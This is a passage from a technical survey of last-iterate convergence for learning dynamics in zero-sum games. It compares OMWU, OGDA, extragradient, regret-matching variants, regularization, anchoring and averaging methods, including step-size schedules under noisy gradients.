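The second difference is never below -δ, so the column player's incentive to move towards its first action is at most 0.01, while its incentive to move the other way can be as large as 1.

The table follows OMWU with eta = 0.1 from equal probabilities. The figures are approximate.

| Round | p | q | Gap of the profile played |
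|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 130 | 0.990 | 0.07 | 0.004 |
| 2,700 | 1 - 10^-30 | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| 5,150 | 0.990 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| 5,300 | 0.52 | 0.495 | 0.24 |

In rounds 1 to 130, the column player's first action does badly while p is small, so q falls. That makes the row player's first action attractive, and p rises to its equilibrium value.

From round 130 to round 2,700, p is above 0.990 and q starts to recover, but very slowly. The row player's first action does better than its second throughout, by up to 0.43 per round. These differences add up in the totals, so the probability of the second action falls to about 10^-30.

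By round 2,700, the column player has reached its equilibrium strategy, and the row player should start to use its second action. But the row player's totals still overwhelmingly favour the first action, and cancelling that lead takes about as long as building it did. Meanwhile q keeps rising, reaching about 0.92 by round 5,150.

**Rounds 5,150 to 5,300.** The row player finally switches, and both players end up almost where they started.

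Later laps are smaller, but only slightly. The first one removes about 5% of the KL divergence from equilibrium.

The gap is misleading here because it stays at or below 0.01 for about 2,500 rounds and then rises to 0.42, higher than at the start. Someone who stopped the run at round 2,700 would conclude that it had converged. At round 5,150, when the current profile is at its worst, the average profile has a gap of about 0.0025, so OMWU remains a good rule for anyone who can use the average.

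The game also causes numerical problems. In double precision, 1 - 10^-30 rounds to 1, so a program that stores only p permanently sets the probability of the row player's second action to zero. Cai and colleagues used 1,000 digits of precision. Storing the totals instead of the probabilities avoids the problem with less computation.

OGDA with the same step size and start also reaches the boundary, after about 30 rounds, and stays there for about 940 rounds while q recovers. Once p is 1, projection discards every further step towards the first action, so p starts to fall as soon as q passes 0.495. Play leaves the boundary about 0.01 away from equilibrium and spirals in, halving the distance about every 540 rounds. At round 5,150 the gap is below 0.0001.

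OMWU would be slow here even without the overshoot, because a multiplicative step changes p in proportion to p(1 - p), which is about 0.01 at this equilibrium. Once OMWU with eta = 0.1 is close to the equilibrium, it needs about 55,000 rounds to halve the remaining distance, roughly 100 times as many as OGDA.

### Forgetfulness

Cai and colleagues proved that for all small δ, and any fixed step size eta below a limit that does not depend on δ, the gap is still above a positive constant at some round later than a constant times 1/(eta·δ). These constants depend on the regularizer but not on δ. So for OMWU, no bound that depends only on T and the number of actions can go to zero as T grows.

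The theorem covers OFTRL with negative entropy, squared length, the log-barrier, and a family of regularizers called Tsallis entropies. Copying each action n times extends it to games with 2n actions per player, and with entropy the gap is as large as before. The squared-length case is the most useful for understanding the cause, because OFTRL then takes the same steps as OGDA until play reaches the boundary, but afterwards overshoots as OMWU does. The problem is therefore that OFTRL adds up all past losses without discounting old ones. Cai and colleagues call a rule forgetful if old losses soon stop affecting its strategy, but they leave a formal definition for future work.

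Smaller steps are unlikely to help. Cai and colleagues prove the result only for fixed steps but conjecture that it also holds for decreasing ones, because players who move more slowly stay trapped for longer. In their test with adaptive steps, OMWU's cycles were smaller, but each took more rounds.

Slow forgetting can also let an opponent who knows the learning rule exploit the learner. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a seller exploits bidders who use rules that, like MWU, favour the action with the best average so far, while bidders who use projected gradient avoid this exploitation in first-price auctions.

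The lower bound is compatible with the convergence theorems. OMWU converges for any fixed δ as the number of rounds grows, but for any fixed number of rounds, some δ is small enough that play is still far from equilibrium near the end. The bound also concerns zero-sum games as a whole, and OFTRL can do better in special classes. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) shows this for harmonic games.

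### Energy loss near the boundary

Lazarsfeld and colleagues explain the slow convergence through the totals themselves. Write each player's strategy as x(i) ∝ exp(z(i)), so that z is -eta times the player's total losses, with the latest counted twice. Their energy function is

log(sum of exp(z(i)) over the row player's actions) + the same for the column player.

If the equilibrium uses every action, any change in this energy equals the change in KL divergence from equilibrium. The KL divergence is a constant plus the energy minus the average of z under the equilibrium strategies. That average never changes, because each equilibrium strategy then earns its player's value of the game whatever the opponent does, and the two players' values sum to zero.

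For small eta, one round of plain MWU raises the energy by about (eta²/2)·V, and one round of OMWU lowers it by about the same amount. V is the variance of the row player's loss over actions drawn from its current strategy, plus the corresponding variance for the column player. In matching pennies at p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, V is 0.187, so with eta = 0.1 the energy changes by about 0.0009, which matches the rise and fall in the example above.

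V is tiny near the boundary because a player who almost always takes one action has almost no variance in its losses, even if another action would be much better. In the hard game, V starts at about 0.061. When p is nearly 1 and q is 0.3, V is about 0.00002, so each round removes about 1/3,000 as much energy as at the start. Under OGDA, a probability near zero can grow as fast as any other.

**The rate for a given game.** For games with a unique equilibrium that uses every action, Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the KL divergence by at most

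1 - eta²·s²·w²/20,

where w is the smallest probability in the current profile and s is a singular value that measures how strongly the losses react to changes in strategy. The step size must be very small, about 0.002 or less in matching pennies. Since w can become exponentially small during the run, the guarantee for a whole run is much weaker. In a two-by-two game started from equal probabilities, w² could be as small as 16^(-1/b), where b is again the smallest equilibrium probability. That is about 10^-12 for b = 0.1 and 10^-120 for b = 0.01.

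Lazarsfeld and colleagues call this dependence on b optimal because they prove a lower bound that is exponential in 1/b. For that bound, they fix the number of rounds T first, then choose a game and starting points for which play stays far from equilibrium up to round T. The bound therefore does not show that play in a given game stays this slow forever. As play approaches the equilibrium, w approaches b, and the guaranteed progress per round is then of order b². The game they use is also much less severe than the upper bound allows, since only one player's equilibrium strategy is near the boundary and the delay grows only like 1/δ. They say the most severe cases have both players' equilibrium strategies close to pure.

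**Uniform rates for the best iterate.** The √(log T / T) rate given earlier for OMWU's best gap in two-by-two games improves on the T^(-1/6) rate that Cai, Farina and colleagues proved in 2025, but it assumes equal starting probabilities. Lazarsfeld and colleagues conjecture that the new rate also holds in larger games. They also prove a lower bound on the best gap for other starting points, so the equal start matters to the rate.

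The distance has no such rate. TV has the lower bound given earlier, and for every T there is a two-by-two game in which the KL divergence is at least 1/9 in every round up to T.

### A longer trial step

One remedy keeps the multiplicative update but adds a trial step, as in EG. Forward-looking best-response MWU (FLBR-MWU) uses a large step size xi for the trial step and a small step size eta for the real step. When xi is very large, the trial strategy is nearly a best response to the opponent's current strategy. Each player then takes the real step against the opponent's likely reply, which does not depend on the accumulated losses.

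Matching pennies shows how much the long trial step can gain. Close to equilibrium, one round multiplies the squared distance by about

(1 - eta·xi)² + eta².

With eta = 0.1, ordinary EG (xi = 0.1) multiplies the distance by 0.995 per round. The factor is 0.51 for xi = 5 and 0.1 for xi = 10. At xi = 20 it is 1.005, so play no longer converges. A good choice of xi can save hundreds of rounds, but the right value depends on the game.

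*Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* proves convergence in two phases, for payoffs between 0 and 1 and n actions per player.

- **Getting close.** With eta at most 1/2 and a large enough xi, play reaches a gap of (4·log n + 6)·eta within about log(n)/eta² rounds. This bound is uniform and does not need a unique equilibrium. For 100 actions and a gap of 0.01, it allows up to 27 million rounds. It concerns the first time the gap gets that small and does not rule out a later rise.
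- **Reaching the equilibrium.** If the equilibrium is unique, eta is small enough and eta·xi is below 1, the gap then shrinks at a linear rate that depends on the game.

No single xi satisfies both conditions, so the paper proposes lowering it between the phases. In practice, the method starts with exact best responses and switches to xi = 100 if the gap has not fallen for 200 rounds. This suits a program that has access to the whole game, but a real player cannot compute the gap without knowing the opponent's payoffs.

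In rock-paper-scissors with eta = 0.1, the version with exact best responses got stuck at a gap of about 0.01. After the switch, the method converged much faster than OGDA with the same eta. Here eta·xi is 10, well outside the theorem's condition, but the calculation above explains why the method still converges. The payoffs (0, 1/2 and 1) and probabilities in this game make the effective trial step much shorter, so near equilibrium the remaining distance is multiplied by about 0.17 each round.

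The results on other games were mixed. On random 101 × 101 games, the two methods performed about equally, and the switch never happened. With a fixed xi, OGDA was faster on random games with 50 and 500 actions, while FLBR-MWU was faster on games with low-rank matrices. On the hard game with δ = 0.01, FLBR-MWU hardly overshot and beat OGDA. Comparing the methods by round somewhat favours FLBR-MWU, because it uses two gradients per round to OGDA's one.

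FLBR-MWU is not a no-regret rule if players actually have to play their trial strategies. In matching pennies with a large xi and a suitable starting point, the row player's regret is at least 0.855T after 2T rounds. The method is therefore better suited to self-play than to play against real opponents.

### Regret matching without a step size

Regret matching, the basis of the strongest poker programs, needs no step size. For each action, a player adds up how much less it would have lost by always taking that action instead of playing as it did. It then plays the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. The variant RM+ also resets negative totals to zero after every round.

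In matching pennies at p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, the row player's regrets for the round are -0.12 for heads and 0.28 for tails. If its total regrets were 7 and 3, they become 6.88 and 3.28, and p falls to 0.677. If they were 0.7 and 0.3, both become 0.58, and p falls to 0.5. The effective step size is the inverse of the sum of the totals. If the totals start at zero, multiplying all payoffs by ten also multiplies the totals by ten, so the strategies stay the same.

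Cai and colleagues connect the reset to forgetfulness. Plain regret matching corresponds to FTRL and RM+ to projected gradient steps, and RM+ performs much better in large games, though the two have similar regret guarantees. Resetting does not guarantee last-iterate convergence, since RM+ and its predictive version fail to converge on a 3 × 3 game. Earlier fixes with proven linear rates modified the updates and added restarts.

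*Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) introduced a version called IREG-PRM+ that needs neither. Each round has three steps.

1. The players compute trial strategies from their totals and read the payoffs there.
2. Each player adds these payoffs to its totals as a prediction, and subtracts the same number from every total so that the length of the positive part does not change. The positive totals give the strategy for the round.
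3. Each player observes the actual payoffs, corrects its totals for the prediction error and resets negative totals to zero.

The correction is orthogonal to the vector of positive totals, so that vector never shrinks, and it grows only if the predictions were wrong. The paper proves that the gap falls like 1/T for the average iterate and like 1/√T for the best iterate. It also reports observing linear convergence of the last iterate, but does not prove it.

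Li and Huang (2026) supplied much of the explanation in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* As play settles, the prediction errors shrink fast enough for the length of the totals to approach a finite limit, so the effective step size approaches a positive limit. They prove that in every two-player zero-sum matrix game, the last iterate converges to a single equilibrium, even if the game has many.

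Their linear rate also requires a unique equilibrium and a limiting step size that, multiplied by the largest singular value of a certain matrix, is below 1. This matrix contains the payoffs for the actions used in equilibrium, with the value of the game subtracted from each entry. If s is the limiting step size times one of the matrix's positive singular values, the distance to equilibrium in the corresponding direction shrinks by a factor of √(1 - s² + s⁴) per round. EG has the same factor in the xy game, so near equilibrium the method behaves like EG with a step size chosen automatically.

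Li and Huang do not prove that this step size will be small enough, but they tested it on 216 random games with 5, 20 or 50 actions per player. In all 184 games where they could measure the limit, the product was below 1, with a median of 0.79 and a maximum of 0.9985. They also show that limits with a product above 1 are unstable. In one constructed 3 × 3 game, play in exact arithmetic follows a path to such a limit, with a product of 1.22. In ordinary arithmetic, rounding errors pushed play off this path after 50 rounds, and the product settled at 0.75.

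It is less clear whether this method could have a uniform last-iterate rate. Li and Huang read the 2024 lower bound as ruling one out because their totals keep all past regrets. But Cai and colleagues proved that bound for OFTRL with fixed steps, and it does not cover a rule that resets negative totals.

IREG-PRM+ needs two gradients per round. Two papers from late 2026 reduce this to one by predicting with the previous round's payoffs, as OGDA does. *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* (Sullins, 2026) recovers the 1/T rate for the average and the 1/√T rate for the best iterate, with bounded regret. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026) gives explicit linear rates for the last iterate of a similar rule, which matched the measured rates on 240 random games.

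In the second paper's comparison, the rule's median asymptotic speed was 0.72 times that of OGDA with a hand-tuned step size, so it eventually needs about 39% more rounds for each further digit of accuracy. This slowdown is small for someone who does not know the scale of the payoffs, since a poorly chosen step size can easily slow OGDA far more.

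## Regularizing, anchoring or playing the running average

Players can get a better last-iterate guarantee than the 1/√T rate of EG and OGDA by changing the game they respond to, pulling every step back towards their starting point, or playing the running average of a learner they simulate privately.

### Adding a pull to the game

Let R be a strongly convex function of the profile, such as half the squared length or the negative entropy, summed over the players. Regularization replaces the game operator F by

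F_tau(z) = F(z) + tau·∇R(z),

where ∇R is the gradient of R and tau > 0 sets the strength of the pull. Each player can compute its own part of the new term alone. The regularized game is strongly monotone, so even plain gradient steps converge at a linear rate if they are small enough.

But they converge to the equilibrium z_tau of the regularized game. That equilibrium satisfies F_tau(z_tau)'(z - z_tau) ≥ 0 for every profile z, and since R is convex,

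F(z_tau)'(z_tau - z) ≤ tau·∇R(z_tau)'(z - z_tau) ≤ tau·(R(z) - R(z_tau)).

The gap of z_tau in the original game is therefore at most tau times the range of R. If the players have m and n actions, this bound is tau·(log m + log n) for entropy and less than tau for half the squared Euclidean norm.

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, study a rule of this kind called magnetic mirror descent. With entropy, a player with losses g updates its strategy x by

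x_new(i) ∝ (x(i)·r(i)^(eta·tau)·exp(-eta·g(i)))^(1/(1 + eta·tau)).

The rule pulls towards the reference strategy r, which Sokota and colleagues call the magnet. If r is uniform, it drops out of the rule. The outer exponent discounts all past losses slightly each round, so the rule has the forgetfulness that OMWU lacks. Sokota and colleagues prove that if eta is at most tau/L², each round divides the KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium by at least 1 + eta·tau.

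Ordinary matching pennies hides the displacement, because its equilibrium already maximizes entropy. Suppose instead that the row player loses 10 when both coins show tails, so A has rows (1, -1) and (-1, 10). Perolat and colleagues plot the same game with the players' roles swapped. The row player's expected loss is

13(p - 11/13)(q - 11/13) + 9/13,

so both players show heads with probability 11/13, about 0.846, at equilibrium. The table uses entropy, equal reference probabilities and the largest step the theorem allows. L is 3.25 here, the largest entry of the centred payoff matrix.

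| tau | Regularized equilibrium (p, q) | Its gap in the original game | Rounds that guarantee a halving of the KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.902, 0.675) | 0.45 | 8 |
| 0.1 | (0.858, 0.832) | 0.052 | about 730 |
| 0.01 | (0.847, 0.845) | 0.0052 | about 73,000 |

Dividing tau by ten makes the result about ten times as accurate but convergence about a hundred times as slow, because both the pull and the permitted step shrink. Extragradient steps avoid the second slowdown because their size does not have to shrink with tau. With them, reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε)/ε rounds, according to Cai, Luo and colleagues' survey of earlier work. The players must then fix the final round in advance and choose tau to suit it, and the guarantee covers only that round.

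Another way to add a pull is mutation. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Abe, Ariu and colleagues, 2022) runs MWU after subtracting mu·(r(i)/x(i) - 1) from the loss of each action i. This correction grows without limit as x(i) approaches zero, which keeps play away from the boundary. At the rest point, all corrected losses are equal and the corrections average to zero under x, so no action can beat the player's average loss by more than mu. The gap is therefore at most 2·mu, regardless of the number of actions. Play approaches this point at a linear rate, but here too the step size must shrink in proportion to mu.

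### Moving the reference

Players can keep a strong pull and still reach the original equilibrium if they move the reference. They run the regularized game for a while, make the resulting strategy the new reference, and repeat. With half the squared distance from the reference as the penalty, and ignoring the boundary, the solution z_k of stage k satisfies

z_k = z_(k-1) - (1/tau)·F(z_k).

This is the proximal point method with step 1/tau. The players carry out each implicit step approximately, through many ordinary ones.

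In the skewed game with tau = 1 and entropy, the first stage leads to (0.902, 0.675), the second to (0.915, 0.835) and the third to (0.874, 0.879). About 50 rounds per stage are enough to bring play close to each solution. The KL divergence from the true equilibrium falls from 0.528 at equal probabilities to 0.092, 0.025 and 0.008. The gap is less regular, at 0.45, 0.16 and 0.42, because an opponent gains much more when a player's probability of heads is slightly off in one direction than in the other.

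Perolat and colleagues prove that the stage solutions converge to an equilibrium if every equilibrium uses all actions, and they conjecture that this condition is unnecessary. In their experiments the method worked even with a very strong pull, so it was less sensitive to tau than a decaying pull. When they let the pull decay in Leduc poker, a small poker game, the best target strength was 0.05, with a gap of 0.10. Runs with lower targets sometimes diverged.

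Their proof gives no rate. Abe, Ariu and colleagues (2023) prove one for every smooth monotone game in *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games*. With squared distances and a reference that is reset after every few multiples of log T rounds, the gap at round T is of order log T/√T. This is slightly worse than the bound for EG and OGDA, so the argument for a moving reference under exact feedback depends on later refinements. A moving reference helps most when gradients are noisy, which the next section covers.

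### Penalizing only one player

In *Asymmetric Perturbation in Solving Bilinear Saddle-Point Optimization*, Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues (2025) avoid the displacement by penalizing only one player. If the row player alone pays (mu/2)·||x||², it effectively minimizes

(max over y of x'Ay) + (mu/2)·||x||².

The first term is piecewise linear and rises with a positive slope in every direction away from the row player's equilibrium strategies. The penalty's slope is at most mu, so a small enough mu cannot move the minimum away from these strategies, although it may determine which of them the player reaches.

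In the skewed game, the row player's solution stays exactly at p = 11/13 for any mu up to about 15.9. But the column player's strategy shifts to offset the penalty, so with mu = 1 it settles at q = 0.793 instead of 0.846. The resulting profile has a gap of about 0.11. Finding the column player's equilibrium strategy takes a second run that penalizes only the column player, and its solution is exact for mu up to about 2.9.

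Abe and colleagues prove a linear rate for alternating gradient steps with this penalty, and also give a version that does not require knowing the limit. The constants depend on the game. The method needs two runs to produce one equilibrium, so it is better suited to a program that solves games than to players who want their joint play to settle at equilibrium.

### A pull that fades

Gradually weakening the regularization avoids both resets and second runs. It must weaken slowly enough for the iterates to track the moving regularized equilibrium, but fast enough to remove the bias.

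Plain gradient steps need eta of order tau/L², so each round removes only a fraction of order tau²/L² of the remaining error. If tau shrinks like 1/√t, that fraction shrinks like 1/t. The error still shrinks just fast enough to match the change in tau, which is also a fraction of order 1/t per round. The bias then falls like 1/√t.

Anchored gradient descent follows this schedule:

z_(t+1) = proj(z_t - alpha_t·F(z_t) + beta_t·(z_0 - z_t)),

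with alpha_t = 1/(L·√(t + 2)) and beta_t = 2/(t + 2). The pull towards the start z_0 has strength beta_t/alpha_t, which is 2L/√(t + 2). A 2019 analysis came close to a 1/√T rate for the unconstrained version but left the exact rate open. *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent* (2026) closed the question with a proof found by an AI system. Chen (2026), in *A Unifying View of Anchoring via Operator-Side Tikhonov Regularization*, notes that a version of the result had already appeared in his dissertation.

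Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Anchored Gradient Descent*, added projections, so the theorem now covers play on the simplex. Adding a fading pull to plain GDA therefore gives a guarantee of the same order as EG's, using one gradient per round and no memory of the previous gradient. The constant is much larger, however. Their bound on the tangent residual is about 223·L·d/√T, compared with 6·L·d/√T for EG, where d is the starting distance from equilibrium.

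### Anchoring an optimistic step

Optimistic methods can keep the step size eta constant while tau, the strength of the pull toward the starting point, fades. Each round then removes a fraction of order eta·tau of the error, so tau can shrink like 1/t. At the regularized equilibrium, the residual equals tau times the distance from the starting point, and monotonicity implies that this distance is at most d. Setting tau to 1/(eta·t) therefore suggests a residual of order d/(eta·t).

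The idea of pulling an iteration back to its start comes from a 1967 paper by Halpern, as *Anchored Extra-Proximal Methods* (2026) recounts. Diakonikolas (2020), in *Halpern Iteration for Near-Optimal and Parameter-Free Monotone Inclusion*, used it to reach the 1/T rate up to logarithmic factors, without needing to know L. Yoon and Ryu (2021), in *Accelerated Algorithms for Smooth Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, removed those factors for unconstrained problems. One round of their method, extra anchored gradient, is

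w = z_t + (z_0 - z_t)/(t + 2) - eta_t·F(z_t),
z_(t+1) = z_t + (z_0 - z_t)/(t + 2) - eta_t·F(w).

The step size starts at 0.618/L and falls to about 0.437/L, and the norm of F after T rounds is at most about 5.2·L·d/T.

Their proof uses a quantity that never rises:

(eta_t/2)(t + 1)(t + 2)·||F(z_t)||² + (t + 1)·F(z_t)'(z_t - z_0).

By monotonicity, F(z_t)'(z_t - z*) is at least 0 for an equilibrium z*, so the second term is at least -(t + 1)·d·||F(z_t)||. The factor in the first term grows like t² and the factor in the second only like t, so their sum can stay below its starting value only if ||F(z_t)|| falls at least as fast as 1/t.

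*Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Monotone Games* gives a version for players in a game, accelerated optimistic gradient. It adds the same pull to both lines of OGDA:

w_t = proj(z_t - eta·g_(t-1) + (z_1 - z_t)/(t + 1)),
z_(t+1) = proj(z_t - eta·g_t + (z_1 - z_t)/(t + 1)).

The players play w_t, so each round needs one gradient. The gap falls like 1/T in every smooth monotone game.

These rates do not contradict the 1/√T lower bound for EG and OGDA, because an anchored rule changes its weights over time and keeps using its first profile. Yoon and Ryu prove that no deterministic gradient method can guarantee a rate faster than order 1/T across all smooth convex-concave problems.

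The unconstrained game discussed with that lower bound shows the difference. The table compares s times the remaining distance after the same 10,000 rounds with a step size of 0.5.

| Singular value s | EG | Anchored EG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0000004 | 0.0002 |
| 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |

Anchoring helps most where EG does worst, but at s = 0.1 it is about 500 times worse than EG. Anchoring still pulls the players towards their starting point in round t, and near equilibrium this pull has to balance the gradient. The residual therefore cannot fall faster than about 1/t unless the players started at equilibrium.

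Anchoring makes convergence much slower in easy games. In matching pennies from p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, EG with eta = 1/(√2·L) reaches a gap of 0.01 within 29 updates and 0.0001 within 61. Anchored EG with eta = 0.5/L takes about 120 and 12,000 updates to reach the same gaps. EG without the anchor is therefore the better choice for high accuracy in a small game.

A moving reference can also be combined with an anchor. In *Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) pull play towards a mixture of the current reference and the first strategy, which has weight 1/(k + 1) in stage k. This improves the rate from log T/√T to log T/T. With L = mu = 1 and eta = 0.2, the theorem requires resetting the reference about every 340 rounds if T is 10,000. The bound's constants are so large that, for two players who start at distance 1 from equilibrium,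 it falls below EG's only after roughly 800 million rounds. In the paper's experiments, however, the method matched or beat both OGDA and anchored OGDA, so the constants are a poor guide to its actual speed.

### Playing the running average

Cai, Luo and colleagues take a different approach, called A2L. Each player privately runs a learner and plays the average of all the strategies the learner has produced so far. The learner needs the losses it would have faced against the other players' hidden strategies, but the player observes losses only against the averages they play.

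If losses are linear in the opponents' strategies, the player can recover what it needs. Let G_t be the loss vector observed in round t. It is the mean of the hidden loss vectors g_1 to g_t, so

g_t = t·G_t - (t - 1)·G_(t-1).

In the four-round matching pennies cycle from the first section, suppose the column player's hidden chances of heads are 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The column player plays the running means 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and the row player observes losses for heads of 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. In round 3 the row player computes 3 × 0.2 - 2 × 0.6 = -0.6, which is the loss of heads against the hidden 0.2. The hidden strategies cycle as before, but the profiles played have gaps of 1.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

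Any guarantee for the average of the hidden learner becomes a guarantee for the last iterate of actual play. With OMWU inside, two players and payoffs between 0 and 1,

gap in round T ≤ (log m + log n)/(eta·T), for eta up to 1/2.

When each player has 100 actions, this guarantees a gap of 0.01 after 1,843 rounds. On a typical random game of that size, the uniform bound for EG guarantees the same gap only after more than 90 million rounds. In the hard two-by-two game of the previous section, A2L would have the players use OMWU's average, which had a small gap even when the gap of OMWU's own profile was largest.

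The recovery step works in two-player matrix games and in polymatrix games, where each player's loss is a sum of terms, one for each opponent. Convergence to equilibrium also requires the game to be zero-sum. The recovery step can fail in a general three-player game because a loss can depend on the product of two opponents' probabilities, and the mean of that product need not equal the product of their means. The formula also fails for curved losses, so A2L does not cover all the monotone games that EG and OGDA do.

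The formula also magnifies errors. If an observed loss is off by 0.001 in round 1,000, the recovered loss is off by about 1. Under bandit feedback, the players therefore need many rounds of sampling for each update.

### Is this only a new name for the average?

Mathematically, A2L proves little that is new about learning, because it takes an old theorem about averages and makes the average the last iterate. Cai, Luo and colleagues openly present the method as a reduction. But the players do play these averaged strategies. An opponent who knows the current strategy can gain no more than its gap, and the bound on that gap holds in every round. Playing the average only in a final round would not give this guarantee in the earlier rounds.

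The objection is stronger if the learning rule is meant to describe behaviour. By round 1,000, new experience can change a player's probabilities by at most 0.001 per round. Golowich and colleagues' economic complaint about averages applies here to the players' own strategies, because they play the running average.

A2L also starts slowly, as averages do. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) observes that averages can retain poor early strategies and converge more slowly than the last iterate, including in its experiments. One remedy is to work in phases, as *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) does. Each phase starts from the pair of strategies that the previous phase produced and is meant to cut that pair's gap by a constant factor.

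### Choosing between them

The table compares versions whose last iterate converges at a rate of about 1/T. Dynamic regret measures a player's losses against the best reply in each round, a harder standard than the best fixed strategy.

| | Moving reference with an anchor | Anchored OGDA | Running average of OMWU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | Pull, step size and reset interval, which depends on T | Step size, from L | Step size, from the payoff range |
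| Extra memory per player | Current reference and first strategy | First strategy and last gradient | Hidden learner, running mean and last observation |
| Regret if everyone uses the rule | Order (log T)² | Dynamic regret of order log T | Dynamic regret of order log T |
| Against other rules | Not covered by the regret theorem | Order √T with shrinking steps | Needs a fallback rule |

None of these memory requirements matters in a matrix game. With neural networks, a reference or anchor requires storing one copy of the network, but a running mean of strategies cannot be stored as simply.

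The differences are larger when an opponent uses another rule. A player with a constant pull toward a fixed reference strategy gives up some payoff indefinitely. For example, if one action always loses 1 and the other always loses 0, entropy regularization with tau = 1 and equal reference probabilities keeps the probability of the worse action at about 27%, so regret grows by about 0.27 per round.

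Anchored OGDA copes best with arbitrary opponents, since its regret is of order √T against any of them when its steps shrink like 1/√t. A player can also adapt the step size to its own gradients, much as Hsieh and colleagues do for OGDA. Anchored EG lacks this regret guarantee, and its regret can grow linearly if the players must actually play its trial profiles.

A2L is the most fragile, because its formula is valid only if everyone else is playing a running average too. Suppose a column player in matching pennies shows tails for 99 rounds and then switches to heads. The row player's observed loss for heads jumps from -1 to 1, and the formula turns this into a hidden loss of 100 + 99 = 199, in a game where no loss exceeds 1. Cai, Luo and colleagues therefore suggest that each player track its regret and switch permanently to a standard no-regret rule if that regret grows faster than log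 T. The switch limits regret to order √T, but the player loses the last-iterate guarantee.

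## Noisy gradients and the choice of two step sizes

Most of the convergence results so far assume that players have exact gradients. A program that estimates payoffs from a minibatch, a small random sample of a large data set, computes the gradient plus noise. The gap of the average iterate still falls like 1/√T with this noise. But the last iterates of EG and OGDA may fail to converge even in bilinear games, as Zheng, Li and So (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*.

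### Why a smaller step does not help

Suppose that in the xy game each gradient reading equals F plus an independent noise vector with mean zero and an average squared length of s². If D is the expected squared distance from equilibrium, one round of EG gives

D_new = (1 - eta² + eta⁴)·D + eta²(1 + eta²)·s².

The factor in front of D is the same as without noise. Each round therefore removes about eta²·D and adds about eta²·s², so D settles at the noise floor where the two balance:

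s²(1 + eta²)/(1 - eta²).

The floor is 1.02·s² at eta = 0.1 and 1.0002·s² at eta = 0.01. The smaller step lowers the floor by only about 2%, but it takes about 6,900 rounds instead of 70 to halve the remaining distance to the floor. OGDA has about the same floor for small steps.

Shrinking the step over time does not help either. *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively* (Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2020) proves that under EG, D never falls below the smaller of its starting value and s², whatever the step sizes. The sum of the squared steps controls both the pull toward the equilibrium and the noise. If that sum is finite, the total pull is too small to bring play to the equilibrium, and if it is infinite, the noise keeps adding as much to D as the pull removes.

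### A long trial step and a short real step

Hsieh and colleagues' remedy is to give the two steps of EG different sizes, gamma for the trial step and a smaller eta for the real one:

w = z - gamma·(noisy gradient at z),
z_new = z - eta·(noisy gradient at w).

In the xy game this gives

D_new = ((1 - eta·gamma)² + eta²)·D + eta²(1 + gamma²)·s².

The pull is now about 2·eta·gamma, while the added noise is still of order eta². If eta is much smaller than gamma, the floor is about eta(1 + gamma²)·s²/(2·gamma), or eta·s²/(2·gamma) when gamma is also small. The floor goes to zero if eta shrinks faster than gamma.

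| Trial step gamma | Real step eta | Noise floor | Rounds to halve the excess over the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.02·s² | 70 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0002·s² | 6,900 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.053·s² | 365 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.013·s² | 70 |

Play in the last row converges as fast as in the first, but its floor is 80 times lower. FLBR-MWU has the same contraction factor near the equilibrium of matching pennies, where the long trial step served only to speed up convergence.

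In a larger game, directions with small singular values have higher floors. If a direction has a singular value of 0.1, the pull is 100 times weaker while the noise is the same, so the floor on the squared distance is about 100 times as high. The gap grows less, because the distance is only ten times as large and the payoffs in that direction are a tenth as large. But play still needs about 100 times as many rounds to reach the floor.

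### Schedules that converge

For general monotone games without constraints, Hsieh and colleagues prove convergence with probability one under three conditions, provided that gamma also stays below a limit of order 1/L:

- the sum of gamma·eta is infinite, so the pull never runs out;
- the sum of eta² is finite, which limits the noise from the real step;
- the sum of gamma²·eta is finite, which limits the noise from the trial step.

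With gamma = 1/t^a and eta = 1/t^b, these conditions become a + b ≤ 1, 2b > 1 and 2a + b > 1. EG has a = b, so it would need both 2a ≤ 1 and 2a > 1, which is impossible. Taking a = 1/3 and b = 2/3 satisfies all three conditions. If the game also has an error bound and the steps have suitable constants, this choice gives a squared distance of order 1/t^(1/3).

Matrix games do not need the third condition. Their gradients are linear, so noise in the trial profile averages out, and gamma can stay constant. With eta proportional to 1/t, the squared distance falls like 1/t. In the xy game, for example, gamma = 0.5 and eta = 2/(t + 20) give a squared distance of about 5·s²/t, or 0.0005·s² after 10,000 rounds.

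The 1/t rate requires a large enough constant in eta, and how large depends on the smallest positive singular value. If the constant is too small, as in eta = 0.1/(t + 20), the starting error falls only like 1/t^0.1, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. A schedule such as eta = c/t^0.9 eventually converges at rate 1/t^0.9 for any positive c, which is only slightly slower than 1/t.

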